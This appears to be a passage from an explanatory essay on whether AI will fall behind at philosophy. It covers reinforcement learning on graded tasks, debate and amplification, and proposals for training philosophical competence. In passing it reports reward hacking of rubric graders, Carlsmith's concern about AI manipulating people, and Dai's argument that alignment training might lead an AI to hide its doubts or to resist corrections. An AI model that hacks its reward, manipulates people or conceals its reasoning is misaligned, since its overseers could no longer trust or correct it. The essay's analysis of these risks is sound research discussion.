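The most likely cause is training on automatically graded tasks, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checker looks for an exact match with a known answer or runs unit tests on a program. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that the method's usefulness depends on having a verifiable truth to check against. Cooper and colleagues likewise attribute models' weakness on unverifiable tasks to training that needs abundant data and reliable feedback.

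This kind of training is the one-move case in the polynomial hierarchy, so Dai's description of the favoured problems fits it well. But developers use it mainly to make models more capable, and they would have the same reason to use it if they had no interest in alignment.

The skills models learn for mathematics and coding do not always carry over to philosophy. Reasoning models had made rapid progress in those two fields, but when Cooper and colleagues tested models from 2025, letting a model reason at length before answering did not typically make it better at judging philosophical arguments.

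Developers can extend reinforcement learning to subjects without an automatic check by writing a rubric, a list of criteria that another AI uses to mark each answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys this approach. In philosophy, a rubric might give marks for stating the opposing view fairly or for answering the strongest objection. But a model may learn to satisfy the marker. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that, in medicine and science, part of the apparent gain disappeared when independent judges marked the answers. The problem may be worse in philosophy, because a marker can more easily see whether an essay mentions an objection than whether it answers it.

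Dai's claim about alignment methods would be easier to test if companies trained their main models with debate or amplification. In March 2024 he noted that they were not deploying such methods, and that seems largely unchanged in 2026. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October that there was "no documented case" of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production, though undocumented use is possible because companies do not publish everything about their training. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review from September, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with little testing at scale. Research on debate continues. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weaker judge gives a stronger model more accurate rewards after hearing a critic.

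Debate and amplification are therefore not known to have contributed to the imbalance of 2026. The imbalance supports the broad worry that AI will leave philosophy behind, but it does not show whether those methods would make things worse.

Companies do use other alignment methods, and often train models on ratings by people or other AIs. Cooper and colleagues suggest that training a model to please its users could harm its judgement, and that safety training could make it worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, which philosophers need to do. They do not measure either effect. If they are right, some alignment methods hold philosophy back for reasons unrelated to complexity theory.

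Scored training can also change a model's philosophical leanings without giving it a new argument. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports such a change in the model Kimi after reinforcement learning on the game with the copy. This kind of change is not progress in decision theory, because a reward for scoring points in a game is not evidence about which theory is right.

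### Would the gap have grown as fast without AI?

Technology was outpacing philosophy long before AI, as Shah pointed out to Dai in February 2019 in the discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Shah suspected he had once confused the claim that technology will advance faster than philosophy with the claim that AI will make the gap grow faster than it otherwise would. He asked Dai for an argument for the second claim.

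Shah's own guess was that AI would not change how fast technology advances relative to philosophy. People are good at technology and bad at philosophy, and he expected AI to have similar strengths and weaknesses because it would develop much as humans did. His examples were two game-playing systems, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, and the early language model GPT-2. If anything, he thought philosophy might gain more. Humans are only just capable of it, which may leave more room for improvement, and AI can learn from the many philosophical texts on the internet, while much technological work needs experiments that yield little data. He called his intuitions extremely fragile.

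Dai replied that there are probably at least ten times as many scientific and engineering papers as philosophical ones. More importantly, he said, scientists can check their work against experiments, simulations and real-world results, so developers can push AI much harder in science without it going wrong. He also expected companies to spend more on technical ability because customers would pay more for it. Shah answered that the economy already spends more on technology than on philosophy, so this spending would continue the existing imbalance, not add to it. He agreed that experiments matter in this way for AI that does research directly. But he thought that if AI had to work through human reasoning, as in amplification, the difficulty was a reason for pessimism about metaphilosophy and did not show that technology would gain more.

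Events since then have partly supported both men. Language models picked up a good deal of philosophy from text, as Shah expected. But automatically graded training then raised their mathematical ability much further, for the reason Dai gave.

Shah's guess is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the gap between technology and philosophy can widen faster even if AI speeds up both equally. Suppose technology advances ten steps a year and philosophy one, so the gap widens by nine. If AI doubles both speeds, the gap widens by eighteen steps a year. In 2018, Dai suggested something stronger, that some kinds of progress would speed up more than others. Testing this would require estimating how fast both fields would have moved without AI, and philosophers have no agreed unit of progress.

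Bentham's Bulldog gives a reason to expect philosophy to keep up later. Philosophy does not need laboratories, so once many AIs can think well, it could advance faster than sciences that must wait for physical experiments. This argument assumes that the AIs are already good at philosophy. Mathematics does not need laboratories either, and its results can be checked reliably.

### Is philosophy different from the sciences?

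Dai's expectation depends partly on philosophy needing different methods from science. The philosopher Timothy Williamson denies that it does. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, he considers philosophy a science that differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. It aims at knowledge and advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers, though like mathematics it is not a natural science. If he is right, an AI that can use the methods of the sciences should also be able to use those of philosophy, and many copies could work on separate parts of a problem at once.

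The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right, though without much confidence. Dai wrote in 2023 that people understand the methods of science much better than those of philosophy, and that it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both. A reader of the post added that logic and set theory give a rough formal model of mathematics, and Solomonoff induction gives one of science, but philosophy has nothing remotely similar. The reader thinks this better understanding explains why people make faster progress in mathematics and science, and why they can improve AI faster in those fields too.

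Another reader argued that physicists and mathematicians can settle their definitions and move on, while philosophers must also examine how people form concepts. The author replied that every science understands the world through concepts, and that philosophy differs from the sciences at most in degree.

Even if philosophy differs from science only in degree, the difference could be enough to slow AI's progress in philosophy. Williamson may be right that philosophers reason much as scientists do, but training an AI by reinforcement also requires a way to mark its answers, and even a science may lack an easy one. The decision-theory results suggest that the important boundary lies within philosophy. Models do almost perfectly on the questions that have an answer key, but nobody knows how to mark the question that divides decision theorists, which is what theory to follow.

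## How could AI be made good at philosophy?

Developers can't use an answer key to train an AI on philosophical questions that nobody knows how to grade. Dai has described two other ways to build an AI that does philosophy. In the white-box approach, people come to understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm, which they code into the AI. In the black-box approach, the AI draws on the minds of human philosophers, so its builders don't need to understand what doing philosophy involves. Developers could also combine the two by using a partial theory of philosophy to help an AI learn from philosophers.

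### Writing philosophy down as an algorithm

Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, makes a concrete start on the white-box approach. Ruthenis thinks the core of philosophical reasoning is finding an ontology, a set of concepts that divides a subject into parts people can study separately. Physics, economics and psychology all grew out of philosophy in this way. To make the idea precise, let L<sub>1</sub>, L<sub>2</sub> and so on be detailed facts about a subject, and let H be a proposed set of concepts. H is a good ontology if, for each fact,

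P(L<sub>i</sub> | H, all the other facts) ≈ P(L<sub>i</sub> | H).

In other words, once you know H, you can learn almost nothing more about L<sub>i</sub> from the other facts. Suppose the facts describe individual trees. Without the concept of a tree, you could learn a lot about one tree from another. But once you have the concept, you already know what trees have in common, and the remaining details, such as the exact number of leaves, are specific to each tree.

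The formula describes a successful result but not how to reach it. Ruthenis suspects that people try divisions partly at random and discard the bad ones, using shortcuts that nobody has identified. The definition may also leave out much of philosophy. According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Bradford Saad, a philosopher who judged the essay, thought it captured a fairly narrow aspect of the subject at best. For example, a better ontology alone seems unlikely to settle whether Dai's player should shut down the game.

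### Learning from philosophers

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts to show what the black-box approach would have to capture. A philosopher proposes ideas and arguments, evaluates existing ones, and changes internally in response to them. This change affects what the philosopher later proposes and accepts. For example, someone who has spent years on a paradox may find different arguments convincing afterwards, without being able to write down what changed.

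Dai expected two of the three parts to be very hard or impossible to learn with machine learning, because there are too few examples of people proposing good ideas and nobody can observe a philosopher's internal state. He found it tempting to believe that machine learning could approximate the third part, evaluation, which would let developers search for the arguments that score best. He thought this shortcut might work, but saw no grounds for confidence that leaving out the other two parts would be safe in the long run.

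Language models can now propose arguments fluently, although the philosophers whom Meng and colleagues interviewed found the AI weak in originality. Evaluating arguments has been harder than the shortcut requires, since the best models still perform well below the ceiling that Cooper and colleagues estimated for this task. The hidden state is still the hardest part to test, because a model revising its answer during a conversation does not show that it would change its mind as a philosopher would after years of work.

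In January 2024 Dai compared the problem to image generators, which then often drew hands with four or six fingers. Good training examples were scarce in both cases. But developers can always photograph more hands, and anyone can count the fingers, whereas good philosophy is slow to produce and hard to recognise.

A reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested building successively better models of philosophical reasoning. Researchers would compare the models with each other and with human reasoning kept out of the training data, then act on answers that most of the models found acceptable. Dai replied that the models might all fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had thought to test. He thought it safer to put excellent philosophers and AI researchers in a protected environment, with no time pressure, and let them decide what to delegate.

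### A ladder and a tournament

Bentham's Bulldog describes two plans that would let AI go beyond its human teachers. The first, an "escalating ladder", relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. For example, it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's work is very good than to match it. Human philosophers would grade AIs, and developers would modify the AIs until they were somewhat better than most philosophers. Those AIs would then grade their successors, and so on. The graders would judge the quality of the reasoning and try to ignore whether they agreed with the conclusion.

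The ladder works only if each generation can judge the one above it. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this ability might run out, but would be surprised if it stopped abruptly. But a gradual drift in the graders' judgement would also cause trouble. If graders slightly favour arguments that sound rigorous, their successors will learn to sound rigorous and may pass on that preference when they become graders. No step brings in outside evidence that would expose the mistake. In an interview for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that AIs can evaluate their successors as well as the plan needs.

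The ladder could fail even with perfect graders. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and still disagree, so better reasoning might never lead them to agree. Bentham's Bulldog proposes training several lines of AIs and trusting them on the subjects where they converge. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if they had all learned from the same human writing.

The researcher Carl Shulman has a plan that does use outside evidence. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One AI might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another might favor simple general theories. The AIs would compete on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. People would then ask the winners the questions whose answers can't be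 checked.

Shulman's plan assumes that the rules which work best on checkable questions also work best on uncheckable ones. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that they might not. A scientist may mostly need simple theories that fit the data, but ethics may also require the right starting intuitions, which the competition does not test. Two AIs could make identical forecasts and still disagree about whether one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering, because no forecast depends on the answer. The plan seems better suited to removing faults that harm reasoning in every subject, such as overconfidence.

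### Philosophy that humans would endorse

The ladder and the tournament both aim at correct answers. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), which Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic wrote in a personal capacity, aims at philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. This target does not require correct answers to exist. Carlsmith sees philosophy as the way people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, which AIs will have to do constantly. For instance, there may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practices to the use of pigs in medical experiments, but people may still want AI to do it their way.

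Carlsmith divides the problem into capability and disposition. He expects capability to come eventually, because an AI that is better than people at everything will be better at human-like philosophy too, but it might come later than safety researchers need it. Disposition worries him more, since an AI could know exactly how people would extend a concept but still do something else.

He thinks a philosophical error threatens humanity's future only if it puts people permanently on the wrong path. People already disagree about whether a fetus is a person, for example, and society still functions. His main example of a dangerous error is manipulation. A very capable AI could predict and control people's reactions far better than a parent can with a child, and nobody has a good account of which ways of influencing people are acceptable. Often the AI could not ask them, because the case might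 be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. It might also know that one wording would get a "yes" and another a "no", so it could not ask without deciding how to influence the answer.

Carlsmith would postpone some other questions, such as policy on settling space, until people have safe AIs to help. He doubts that the question of manipulation can wait, because those AIs could manipulate the researchers working with them.

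Carlsmith first suggests that developers collect examples of first-rate philosophical reasoning, especially from people who had to apply a principle to a new case in practice. Developers would also train related skills, such as logic and well-calibrated forecasting, and ask the best human philosophers to evaluate arguments they could not have produced themselves. To go further, developers would need scalable oversight. Carlsmith also wants experiments in which a model reflects on its ethical views, or even modifies itself in a contained setting, so that researchers can study the results. Researchers could use tools for inspecting a model's reasoning to check whether it reached an answer in a trustworthy way.

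He concedes that ethics may be harder than other work that lacks quick feedback. Researchers who want to evaluate long-range forecasts can practise on short-range ones. In ethics they can see which views win agreement, but they never get a result that shows which views are right.

Dai commented that the essay did not emphasise such difficulties enough. He doubted that current tools could overcome slow, expensive human feedback with no trustworthy standard behind it. Human evaluations seemed unsafe to him once a superhuman AI was optimising against them, and an AI could look competent while missing important parts of human philosophy. He pointed out that philosophers disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to either impose their own tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce the whole range of traditions, and he found neither option attractive.

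Carlsmith treats the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow as a form of the question of whom it should be aligned to, and he leaves both open. That is reasonable for a research agenda, but a company has to choose when it picks examples and graders.

### Would competence come by default?

Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that humanity could, at least in principle, create AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly. That estimate doesn't cover when this would happen or whether it would take special effort. Bentham's Bulldog is unsure whether AIs would become competent at philosophy by default. One encouraging precedent is that humans became able to do philosophy even though evolution selected them for reproduction.

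When OpenAI's o1 was the leading model, a commenter on the EA Forum gave a 30 or 40% chance that a superintelligence would be philosophically competent without special effort by its developers, assuming it was already trying to do what people want. "Competent" here means only that the AI would not cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy. The commenter also cited a 27% forecast on the website Metaculus that AI philosophical competence would be "solved" five years after artificial general intelligence, but advised readers not to put much trust in it.

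The commenter was answering someone who expected AI to be competent at philosophy "in some sense" by the time of strong superintelligence, and who then separated weak competence from strong. Weak competence is good reasoning about questions that have empirical answers nobody can yet test, such as whether a planned AI would do something its users would later regard as terrible. Researchers can train this skill by giving the AI practice problems whose answers they know and it doesn't. Strong competence includes subjects like metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, which seem to have no empirical answers. Dai's worry is largely about strong competence, which the optimistic prediction didn't cover.

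Another commenter doubted the problem was urgent, because people would notice that an AI was bad at philosophy and would not give it power. Dai thinks partial improvement could remove that protection. Almost nobody trusted AI to do philosophy at the time, but many more people might if it seemed to improve without becoming reliable.

### Could alignment training suppress doubt?

Dai has also argued that making an AI more aligned could make it worse at philosophy. This made him less hopeful about getting AIs that are both aligned and good at philosophy.

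The argument starts from the fact that metaethics is unsolved, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about the nature of values. If there are objective moral truths, an AI may have to follow them when they conflict with what its users want. If an agent's real values are the ones it would reach after long reflection, an AI's real values may differ from any human's. An AI that takes these possibilities seriously cannot be sure that it ought to be aligned with humans, so training it to be sure could suppress or distort its reasoning.

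The AI might settle on the view that there are no moral truths, because that view is the easiest to combine with serving humans. It might claim to be uncertain about ethics but never doubt its own values. It might also keep its doubts and hide them, which would mean the training had made it deceptive. Dai sees a similar conflict with corrigibility, because an AI that understands important matters better than its overseers would often have to accept corrections that are wrong.

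One commenter suggested dividing the work among several systems. One AI could research philosophy without acting on it, another could use the results to plan on behalf of people, and simpler tools could follow instructions. The commenter was not sure this would avoid the conflict. Another reader asked whether alignment training pushes for certainty, since an aligned AI might acknowledge its moral uncertainty.

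The argument is weakest on this question. People keep promises without first settling metaethics, and an AI could accept correction because it was unsure of its own values. Dai's point about corrigibility suggests that this reason would weaken as the AI became more competent than its overseers. But the conflict is clearest when training demands certainty, and Dai does not show that alignment requires it.

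### Waiting for help or slowing down

A philosopher who now works full-time on AI safety told Dai that it made sense to wait for AI's help. This philosopher expects aligned AIs to be corrigible assistants with no philosophical views of their own to act on. Such an assistant could set out every position in a debate, the objections to each, the replies, and the objections to those replies. Human philosophers spend whole careers on a small part of this work, and their mistakes stop others from relying on it.

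Dai replied that the map grows exponentially and nobody knows how much of it is needed to solve a given problem. Choosing which branches to explore takes judgement, and philosophers who have read the same arguments still reach different conclusions. The map might become too large for anyone to read in time. People would then be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusions, especially if AI had sped up technology and created urgent philosophical problems about how to use the new technology.

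The proposal would probably speed up a lot of philosophical work, but it leaves the final judgement to people, which is where philosophers already get stuck. Dai has long doubted that AI can supply that judgement unless people first make progress on metaphilosophy. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he writes that such progress may take decades or longer, judging by comparable fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. He therefore favours a pause in AI development, and lists work on metaphilosophy and on AI's philosophical competence among the ways to use the time.

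Carlsmith thinks people need to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path, as they always have. A critic on LessWrong worried that Dai and others would define the problem too broadly to solve, then use the lack of a solution to justify measures with serious downsides, such as a pause.

### Is there a problem to solve?

One reader made the same complaint about breadth in reply to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a 2023 post in which Dai asked why almost nobody else was working on the subject. The reader argued that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up at metaphilosophy, and that a category containing everything is usually a sign of confusion. They also suspected that there is no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. They expected to learn more by building a company, because people who act in the world find out when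 they are wrong.

Dai asked which philosophical questions a company would clarify, and the reader answered that their company had made them less confused about everything from practical decisions to their own values. Dai agreed that there might be no correct metaphilosophy and wished more people would study the possibility. Another reader thought the work would be more urgent if no method were correct. People could not rely on a smarter AI to discover one, and would need to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they delegate.

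That answers the objection about correctness, but metaphilosophy is still so broad that nobody could tell when they had finished solving it. Carlsmith's question about manipulation is narrower, and researchers could make progress on it without a theory of all philosophy.

### Work so far

Little effort has gone into making AI good at philosophy. In 2023 Dai described the positions of four people he knew. One expected to hand the philosophical questions to uploaded human minds, and another was confident in an idea but too busy to publish it. The third kept metaphilosophy in the back of their mind while working on other things, and the fourth thought it important and neglected but was better suited to alignment.

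In 2024 Cotton-Barratt and the research group AI Impacts announced $25,000 in prizes in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. AI Impacts reported that the competition drew 90 entries and that Dai withdrew from the judging because of timing. Rudolf Laine won the top prize of $7,000 with an essay arguing that much of wisdom comes from applying stored lessons instead of searching for a new solution each time. David Manley, a philosopher on the panel, objected that stored lessons include superstitions. He also questioned whether developers should build systems whose insights people trust but whose reasoning they cannot follow.

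Chris Leong won $4,000 for comparing ways to train a wise AI, including having it imitate people a laboratory considers wise. One judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, found the comparison useful but was not convinced that imitation was the best choice. The winning essays mostly presented concepts and proposals rather than trained systems.

Dai returned to the subject in a June 2026 interview with Moorhouse for Forethought. They discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before trusting AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether a good future needs philosophers to reach agreement or only needs well-designed institutions.

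Dai has complained that alignment teams at AI companies have almost no oversight from professional philosophers, which he compared to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists. The philosopher who favoured waiting for AI's help replied that at least a few philosophers at Anthropic work on alignment.
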